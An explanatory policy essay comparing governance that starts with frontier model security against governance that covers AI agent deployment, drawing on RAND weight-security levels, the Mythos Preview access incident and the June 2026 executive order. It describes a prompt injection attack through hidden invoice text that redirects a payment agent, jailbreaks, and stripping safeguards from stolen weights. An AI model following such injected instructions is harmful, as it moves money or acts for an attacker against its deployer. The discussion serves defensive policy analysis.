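# Should AI governance start with model security or cover the deployment of AI agents?

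## The two positions and the terms they use

AI governance means the laws, standards and official practices that governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Governments have few staff who know the technology well and limited political capacity to make new rules, so they must choose what to govern first. On the model-first view, governance should begin with the security of the most capable AI models and widen once that works. On the deployment view, governance must cover from the start how people and organisations use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) and what those agents can access.

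Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat the related question of whether to regulate models or their uses as central to policy on frontier AI, the most capable AI of the day. US policy has so far leaned towards regulating models and the companies that make them. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that by August 2026 three states had passed safety laws for frontier AI, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

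### One model, two uses

An AI model is a very large set of trained numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. People rarely use a model on its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The EU AI Act, as reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), also treats models as components of AI systems, not as systems in their own right.

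A building-supplies firm might pay an AI company for access to a model. At first, an accounts clerk uses it as a chatbot, pasting in a supplier's invoice and asking for a reply, then reading the draft and sending it. Later, the firm connects the same model to its mailbox and payment system, with a standing instruction to deal with invoices. Software now feeds each new email to the model. The model outputs a command, such as to pay a bill or answer a query, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as its next input. This loop repeats until the firm has settled the invoice. The model's weights haven't changed, but the firm now has an AI agent, which is a model joined to software, tools and permissions that let it carry out tasks in several steps with little human involvement.

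Whether a system counts as an agent depends on how independently it works, which is a matter of degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set a practical threshold and catalogued 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three uses of a tool without step-by-step instructions, handle loosely worded tasks, and have write access to a computer, which let it change things as well as read them. The clerks' chatbot would not qualify because it has no write access.

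Permissions are what an agent is technically able to reach or do, such as reading files, running code or spending money. They differ from instructions. If a firm tells its agent to pay only known suppliers, that is an instruction. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that such instructions make a bad course of action less likely but don't strictly prevent it. If the payment system refuses every transfer to a new account, the firm has limited the agent's permissions, and the limit holds whatever the model outputs.

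The AI company in this example is the developer, because it trained the model. The building-supplies firm is the deployer, because it put the model to use. (Bengio and colleagues use "developer" more loosely, for anyone who builds or adapts AI, which would include the firm's own IT department.) A developer can also be a deployer. In internal deployment, it uses a model inside its own organisation, often before public release, for instance to write code on its research computers. Pre-release review, in which a government or outside body tests a model before it becomes widely available, may therefore begin after the model has been in use for some time.

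The two arrangements at the firm fail differently. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a line of invisible text that tells any AI reading it to pay a different account. In this attack, called prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if its user had given them. If the trick works on the chatbot, the clerk gets a strange draft and may well notice. If it works on the agent, the agent sends the money to the fraudster's account. Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often do harm through a person who acts on their output, whereas agents can do it directly. In *AI Agents*, Shamir (2024) used the same contrast to argue that rules written for language models would not be enough once those models could act.

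### Three meanings of "model security"

Some people use "model security" to mean guarding the weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Others mean testing a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Still others mean making the model resist manipulation, whether by a user who talks it out of its safeguards (a jailbreak) or by hidden text in a document it reads, such as an invoice.

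Developers treat some of these separately in their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent evaluator of AI, has separate headings for weight security, the levels of dangerous ability that call for new precautions, and measures to stop people misusing a model after release. The three are also developing at different speeds. Guarding weights draws on ordinary information security, where the research organisation RAND has defined five levels. Testing for dangerous abilities is newer, and Jade Leung of the UK AI Security Institute called it an "evolving science" in ITPro's *There needs to be an order of magnitude more effort*, an account of a panel at a 2025 security conference.

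The differences are large for the building-supplies firm. If a thief copies the AI company's weights, the firm's agent still works as before. A test that finds no skill at making weapons doesn't show how the agent would handle forged invoices. Only resistance to manipulation protects the firm's bank account, and it does so only partly.

Much of the disagreement between the two positions comes from confusing safeguards inside a model with protection of its weights. In the essay behind the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. This is an objection to relying on safeguards inside the model, not to securing the weights, so a supporter of the model-first view who cares mainly about theft can accept it. People also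 mistake protecting the weights for security as a whole. In *Locked Down*, Leicht imagines a security-minded official asking an AI company whether people can train the safeguards out of a downloaded model, whether rivals can copy its abilities by collecting its answers, and whether a paying customer will find a jailbreak. These are all security concerns, but better protection of the developer's servers would settle none of them.

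### The argument for starting with the model

The model-first argument rests on four premises.

1. Few developers can build the most capable models, so governments have few places to act.
2. The worst harms come from the most capable models.
3. Some losses cannot be undone.
4. Regulators must learn on a narrow task before they take on a wide one.

The easiest premise to support is that there are few developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that because training is expensive, international governance could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the United States alone, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. Agents also depend on a small number of developers, since nearly all of the 30 agents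 in Staufer and colleagues' index run on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini. An improvement to those three would reach most of the market, including the building-supplies firm, without anyone having to inspect the firm.

The premise has two weaknesses. First, ability is becoming less confined to the largest models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a small open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, that matched a larger OpenAI reasoning model once it had a better method for using computing time on each question. Belfield had said that his own case would be much weaker if better algorithms made ability less dependent on huge training runs. Second, having only a few companies to regulate helps only if the regulator has enough staff to deal with them. The Institute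 for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would hold back releases only if CAISI could keep up.

The worst harms Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind are large cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Goemans and colleagues, who argue for looking beyond the model, concede that agents' striking achievements have come from frontier or near-frontier models. But they argue that as cheaper models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the most capable agents get no better. The premise that frontier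 models set the limit on what agents can do seems sound, but it has little bearing on smaller and more frequent losses, since a mediocre model with authority over payments can empty an account.

Stolen weights are the clearest case of irreversible harm. A developer cannot take back a stolen copy, and Leicht notes that people who hold a model's weights can train its guardrails away. The building-supplies firm can cut off its agent's access in an afternoon, though it may never recover the fraudulent payment. Deployment can therefore cause permanent losses too, but they affect only the firm and its suppliers, while any number of attackers could use a stolen model for years.

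The premise about learning is that a government should master simpler tasks before it attempts harder ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan write of a "dearth of technical expertise" in government and think the main task of frontier regulation, for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Belfield sketched a phased path from risk assessments before training, through better security and audits of data centres, to official decisions on release. The same reasoning can apply to diplomacy. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want talks between the two countries to stay modest and technical. Goemans and colleagues state the worry that widening governance too early spreads resources thin and leaves a patchwork of rules, but they reply that a government that waits for model-level rules to fail will have nothing else ready.

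The learning argument supports a narrow start, but that start need not be with models. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* also puts learning before prescriptive rules, but it recommends learning about agents, in sandboxes and testbeds where companies try new systems under a regulator's supervision. A financial regulator could begin with payment agents alone, a task at least as narrow as reviewing frontier models.

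### The argument for covering deployment from the start

The deployment view has four premises of its own.

1. Harm depends on an agent's permissions and surroundings.
2. Agents are already in use.
3. Early practice is hard to change later.
4. A model's test results do not carry over to every agent built on it.

Supporters of covering agent deployment want rules that limit an agent's permissions and tools, require human authorisation for high-risk operations, assign responsibility clearly, and require records detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists rules of this kind in its criteria for judging governments.

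The invoice example largely supports the premise about permissions. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) extends that premise from software to institutions, arguing that a well-behaved model can still do harm inside an organisation with weak oversight or conflicting incentives. A model's surroundings can also make up for its faults. Daniel Rohrer of the chipmaker Nvidia, on the panel that ITPro covered, said that a general-purpose model may be able to do 3,000 things, but a given system needs only one, and the system's owner can restrict the model to that one. If Rohrer is right, deployers can provide some of the cheapest security available.

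Few dispute that AI agents are in use, but how widely is less clear. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, a phrase that covers many idle pilot projects. In *AI Slowdown Debate Leaves Security Teams With a Bigger Problem*, Underhill (2026) described security staff who, by September 2026, had to protect agents already running while industry leaders debated a slowdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls agents a rapidly growing source of risks and says those risks are holding back adoption.

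Few existing AI rules were written with agents in mind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores six regulatory regimes, including the EU AI Act and China's rules, from 0 (no provision covers a given layer of the technology) to 3 (a specific, enforceable duty covers it). Four of the six score 0 for agents. The other two score 1, for a passing mention in a voluntary framework and an entry in a standard's list of risk factors. General duties on deployers still cover some of what agents do, so a score of 0 does not mean that agents are unregulated.

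The premise about early practice has the weakest evidence. EM360Tech, a trade publication, describes a habit that shows how it might work: companies give agents broad access through employees' logins or generic machine accounts, then struggle to tell whether a person or an agent took a given action. If the building-supplies firm's agent signs in as the head clerk, and a year later other software depends on that login, separating the agent from the clerk means rebuilding all of that software. The example is plausible, but it doesn't measure how hard such habits are to reverse. Rules can also be hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. They call this the "evidence dilemma".

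Goemans and colleagues identify three ways in which a system can become more capable than tests of its model showed. It can use more computing time on each problem. It can gain tools and surrounding software, as with Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a model to a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw. Its owner can add assets that the testers lacked, such as a government's secret list of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues also say that most systems built on frontier models do not push the limits of ability at all, so the problem lies with a minority that is hard to identify beforehand.

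Besides these gains in ability, a model's resistance to manipulation can change between the test and the workplace, usually for the worse. John Flynn of Google DeepMind told the 2025 panel that his team ranks models by how well they withstand attacks such as prompt injection, but that the ranking does not always match what happens once a model is part of an application with tools. Testing the finished agent would be the obvious remedy, but Staufer and colleagues found published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of their 30 agents.

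Eight cases, most of them from 2025 and 2026, test these premises.

| Case | Premise it tests |
|---|---|
| Protection of model weights from theft | Some losses cannot be undone |
| The US executive order of June 2026 on voluntary review before release | Regulators must learn on a narrow task first |
| Experiments on whether a secure model makes a secure agent | A model's test results do not carry over to every agent |
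| OpenClaw, agent software that drew wide attention in early 2026 | Agents are already in use |
| The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by OpenAI agents under test | The worst harms come from the most capable models; harm depends on permissions and surroundings |
| Official guidance for organisations that deploy agents | Early practice is hard to change later |
| The EU AI Act, which regulated models before most uses | Regulators must learn on a narrow task first; early practice is hard to change later |
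| Laws and proposals aimed at the developer, the model or the agent's permissions | Few developers, so few places to act |

### Order and emphasis

"First" can refer to order in time or to share of effort. A new agency with forty staff would follow a sequence if all forty worked on frontier models for three years and only then turned to agents. If thirty worked on models and ten on agents from the start, the agency would have an emphasis, and a supporter of the deployment view could accept that split without giving up their position.

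Much of the writing that appears to take a side is about emphasis rather than order. Goemans and colleagues want other kinds of governance to complement rules on models, and expect those rules to stay important. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* cautions that frontier regulation would address only a small fraction of the policy problems AI raises, which is compatible with doing it first. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and rejects blanket statements either way. Belfield comes closest to proposing a sequence, but his phases for domestic regulation all concern the training and release of frontier models, and he says he does not mean to call other AI, or its governance, unimportant.

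The model-first view also needs a definition of when model security "works", because that definition determines when governance widens. The wait might be very long if "works" means that no foreign intelligence service could steal the weights, but it might be a year if it means that a government body has tested one generation of models and learned from it.

The small number of developers, the severity of the worst harms and the permanence of some losses are all reasons to put a great deal of effort into models and to begin soon. Of the four model-first premises, only the one about learning is a reason to leave agents unregulated in the meantime. On the other side, the premises about permissions and test results show that governments will need rules for agents at some point, while the spread of agents and the difficulty of changing early practices are reasons to want them now. The disagreement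 about order is therefore narrower than the two positions make it look. It is about whether a regulator loses more by dividing its attention early or by letting habits such as the shared login spread while it learns.

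## Protecting model weights from theft

The risk of weight theft seems to be the strongest reason to start with model security. A government would ask a few companies to guard one well-defined thing, and a theft could not be undone. How much this achieves depends on whether developers can stop a determined thief and how long a stolen model would remain more capable than freely available ones.

### Why nobody can call back a stolen model

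A developer stores a model's weights in computer files, which take up terabytes for the largest models. A thief who copies the files leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for some time. The developer then has no way to delete the copies, and the thief can pass them on to anyone.

A thief also avoids the cost of training a model and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The thief would still need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND's researchers thought a thief might work that out from the weights.

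Most of a model's safeguards stop working once its weights are stolen. The building-supplies firm reaches its model through the AI company's servers, where the company can block requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The company can do none of this when a thief runs the model on other machines. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, which the thief can change. Training the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing takes a tiny fraction of the original computing. A thief who stole a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the built-in safeguards, could skip this step. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, points out that developers commonly keep such versions for research and testing.

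Powerful models have leaked before. RAND's researchers cited a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, though they were sure in only one case that a leading model had leaked permanently. These cases are good evidence that leaks last, but because both models were far weaker than those of 2026, they are poor evidence of the damage a leak would do now.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

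RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies. They listed 38 routes, in nine categories, by which an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. Many are everyday hacking, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or using a stolen password. Others include bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, picking up signals that leak from hardware, and staging an armed break-in. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The researchers found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these routes somewhere.

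Blocking one route to theft does little to block the others. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if someone bribes an engineer or steals a forgotten copy from a poorly guarded machine.

The experts then scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Each of the five security levels describes what a developer needs to thwart the corresponding class and all weaker ones.

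| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and standard cloud security |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with a log of all sensitive access |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
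| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at level 4 relies on the size of model weights, which makes them easier to guard than most secrets. An answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes, whereas the weights take up terabytes. If a device lets out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which gives the developer time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and expected little inconvenience, while others expected it to fail and to interfere with legitimate work.

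Experts agreed on what the two lowest security levels require but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some believed that level 3 would hold off any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A government that waited for level 5 before addressing AI agents therefore could not say when it would begin.

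The levels also don't cover what researchers know. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to the techniques that make models better and found 44 routes for stealing them. A few lines of code or a short conversation can give a technique away, so limits on outgoing data will not contain it. A rival still has to train a model with the technique, so the loss takes effect more slowly than a theft of weights. Even so, a country's companies could lose some of their lead even if the government secured every weight file.

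### Where the leading developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly level 3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not a well-resourced state. This is an outsider's estimate, and developers withhold details that would help attackers. Some of the developers' measures go beyond level 3. Anthropic, for instance, lets only approved programs run on certain systems, which is a level 4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but it does so through its network, while level 4 requires limits in hardware.

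Anthropic has been unusually open about how much its security still needs to improve. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security of about level 4 for any developer whose models reach either of two thresholds. One is the ability to replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The other is the ability to automate, or greatly speed up, the work of large research teams. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation if other developers do not, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

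Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last revised in October 2026, sets a target of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The company thinks its systems could plausibly pass the research threshold as early as the start of 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but on the published dates, the models that most need protection could arrive months before the improvements are in place. Anthropic's work on isolated networks has gone faster than it expected. In May the company doubted that such networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, though it had postponed the matching physical security.

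On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the two reasons were better protection of the weights and better alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress falls short.

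OpenAI bases its security requirements on what a model can do. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's rules require extra security for such a model during development, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports this principle but describes the details as vague or missing. It proposes starting with the models that developers use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least restricted, and protecting the riskiest of them against the attackers that level 4 is meant to stop.

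Some evidence suggests that current defences fall well short of that. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, recounts how a security startup called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking control of two employee accounts, one of the most ordinary routes on RAND's list. Access to a company's internal systems does not by itself let an attacker copy its weights, which a developer can guard separately, so the episode supports Harjas's worry about state hackers without proving it.

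Few of these standards have the force of law. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) described the security requirements in California's and New York's frontier AI laws as generic. Lohn suggested that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, might issue binding directives to AI developers, as the transport security agency has done for pipelines and railways. But CISA had lost staff to layoffs and lacked steady leadership. Guarding weights may be a narrow task, but the government currently lacks the people to do it. In June, Anthropic proposed a smaller step in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which classes the theft of weights as a critical safety incident. Prompt reporting would give possible victims some warning, though it would not recover a stolen model.

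### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. By most accounts, a small group outside those partners gained access to it the same day. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin for public bodies from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, puts the group at three people, based on press reports.

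Bloomberg broke the story, and Fortune (2026) summarised it. One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Its members used the model regularly for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. By 28 April the company had revoked the access.

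None of these accounts reports that anyone copied the weights. The group had access to a running model, and Anthropic could revoke that access. If they had copied the weights, revoking it would not have stopped them from using the model.

The weakness was ordinary. RAND's list includes vendors with access to sensitive information, and level 3 requires a developer's suppliers to be about as secure as the developer itself. The incident therefore casts some doubt on whether developers apply level 3 consistently, but it doesn't show that the weights were exposed, because a company can guard them more tightly than the service that runs on them. The failure was also in an outside firm's permissions, which are closer to what supporters of the deployment view want to regulate than to anything in a model's training.

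Withholding a model from release can make it more attractive to steal. Lohn pointed out that China could not try Mythos and would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. Developers also hold long lists of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. These lists would be valuable to an intelligence service even without the model. But Lohn called China's incentives mixed. Its government blocks American AI services, worries about depending on foreign technology, and seems more interested in spreading cheap, adequate models than in owning the best one.

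A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, a company sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights and usually performs somewhat worse than the original, but it costs far less than starting from scratch. Lohn told the commission that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company had all accused Chinese developers of distillation, and OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a coordinated campaign. Server security does little to prevent distillation because the attacker can use the model as an ordinary customer would. RAND's researchers suggested limiting how many queries one account can make, but an attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts. The law is also unsettled, and Lohn could not say whether US statutes on computer fraud, copyright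 or economic espionage prohibit distillation. A Senate bill introduced in April 2026 might make it more clearly illicit, though Lohn doubted that the bill was strong enough to stop it.

### What open-weight models leave to protect

RAND's researchers excluded published models from their study because guarding a file that anyone can download is pointless. The value of guarding a closed model therefore depends on how much more capable it is than published ones.

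Lohn estimated in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models, so half a year is a reasonable figure for the open-weight gap too. It is a rough average of past releases, and the gap is wider if it includes the stronger models that American developers have not released.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and a downloadable model matches it in July. A thief who takes the weights in February has five months in which few others have the same abilities, while one who takes them in June has only one month. The theft is irreversible in both cases, but the thief's advantage ends in July. Good security therefore gains a few months for each generation of models, and the developer has to secure the next generation too.

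Comparing only the best model on each side may understate the American lead over China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real US advantage is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. If so, a state that stole a model's weights would still lack the computing power to run nearly as many copies as its rivals. This limit offers less protection against criminals, who might need only enough computing power for a single attack.

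Many American companies already find the downloadable models good enough. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on 20 November 2026 that startups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. Their proposed ban is a rule about deployment. Once a model's weights are public, a government can only restrict where people use the model, including in any agents they build on it.

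Supporters of guarding weights reply that a lead of a few months can be enough. A model that finds software flaws is as useful for repairing them as for exploiting them, so defenders who get it first can fix critical software before attackers have anything comparable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" for this reason.

Finding a flaw and writing a repair, or patch, takes less time than getting the patch installed. According to Lohn's testimony, many organisations wait to install patches because some systems are hard to restart and patches occasionally crash computers. Meanwhile, an attacker can study a published patch, work out which flaw it repairs and attack those who have not installed it. AI speeds up that work too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites figures that put the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a way to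 exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. Half a year may be too little time to patch for a water utility that can stop its pumps only once a year, though it is a long time for the maker of a web browser that updates itself overnight.

Delaying the theft of model weights therefore helps most when the people who run software are ready to use the extra months to patch it. Patching is a different job from governing AI agents, but much of it falls to the same organisations, and a government that dealt only with developers would leave it undone. The argument that delay gives defenders time is also weaker outside computing. A software patch can't protect people from a new pathogen, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that detecting biological threats and producing countermeasures take longer to scale up. If a model made biological weapons much easier to build, a six-month delay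 would help less, and if the model were stolen in that time, the harm could outlast any lead.

### Talks between the United States and China

When the United States and China discussed AI in 2026, their first stated aim was to keep non-state actors, such as criminal and terrorist groups, from exploiting the most powerful models. This was an easy aim to start with because both governments would suffer if such a group obtained a model that could break into banks or help make a biological weapon, and neither has to slow its own research or let the other inspect its models to prevent that. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a similar position on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, when both backed a treaty against their spread while continuing to build their own.

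An agreement of this kind could also make the security problem smaller. Anthropic's policy sets the level of protection according to the strongest plausible attacker not restrained by credible rules. If states could effectively bind one another not to steal weights, developers would need only level 3 protection, against criminals and insiders. The talks have not come close to that. The two governments suspect each other of theft, and espionage is hard to verify. China's part in the original aim is also awkward, because its companies publish the weights of their best models, which anyone, including terrorists, can download.

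By the end of November, talks between the United States and China had produced more topics than commitments. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after a summit in September the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Donald Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, which reported the remark, found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. If Bessent's account is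 right, the leaders' most specific agreement in Shenzhen was to limit how their armed forces use AI, rather than to restrict who can obtain AI models.

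## The US executive order of June 2026 and review before release

On 2 June 2026, ahead of the September summit with China, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of the most capable AI models before their release. The review covers only a few models and only their skill at hacking, so the order is a fair test of the premise that regulators should learn on a narrow task first.

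### Claude Mythos Preview

The order followed two months of alarm about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April and offered only to selected partners. Most large programs contain vulnerabilities, mistakes that let an outsider make the program do something its owner did not intend. An attacker has to find one and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Mythos could do both by itself in real software, as Ferren and Nguyen note in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations.

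Anthropic restricted the release so that defenders could use the model first. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks both used private access to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. A lead of a few weeks may have been enough for them to do this.

Some of the companies with early access also warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure. Officials then began looking for ways the government could control such models. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with new drugs. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who dismisses most warnings about the technology, conceded that the cyber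 risks of Mythos were "more on the real side".

### The provisions of the order

Trump did not adopt Hassett's idea. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, decides which models qualify, but must first consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, the cybersecurity agency.

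The second was a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- choose, together with the government, the "trusted partners" that will get early access.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, so the public may wait longer. If a company planned to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from the start of September, and general release might follow weeks after the partners start work. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expect this kind of staged release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, they advise developers and their customers to plan for delays.

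Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises officials to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This provision doesn't remove powers that officials hold under other laws.

In the same order, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. It would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm which ones were real, and help distribute patches in order of urgency.

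The order mentions AI agents only in section 4, which concerns crime. That section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to obtain data unlawfully. Prosecutors might have a case against a fraudster who hijacked the building-supplies firm's payment agent, but the order does not limit what the firm's agent could access.

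Trump had nearly signed an earlier version in May, with a 90-day review period. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts that the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony and cancelled it hours before, reportedly after phone calls from Sacks and others. Their main objection was that the review would slow American developers in the race with China. A less prominent legal concern was that a voluntary system could become a licensing system. Twelve days later, Trump signed the version with a 30-day review period. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, saw no other major difference from the leaked May text.

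### Export controls and GPT-5.6

Within two weeks the government used a different power, export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both. The ban on foreign use ended public access altogether, perhaps because an online service can't easily check every user's nationality.

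Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that officials were responding to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common to many openly available models. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing one company's models did little to remove the danger. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and the models returned on 1 July.

OpenAI avoided a ban by agreeing to a request, and on 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) records OpenAI's view that such a process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to press reports cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto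 Licensing System*.

Officials also began to decide who could use models before general release. In April, Anthropic had picked its own partners for Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises a later CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early users. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

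### A framework that the public cannot read

On 4 August the White House showed the finished framework to leading AI companies. It does not plan to publish the document, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A group of officials from various agencies reviews the models, and developers must keep submitted models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

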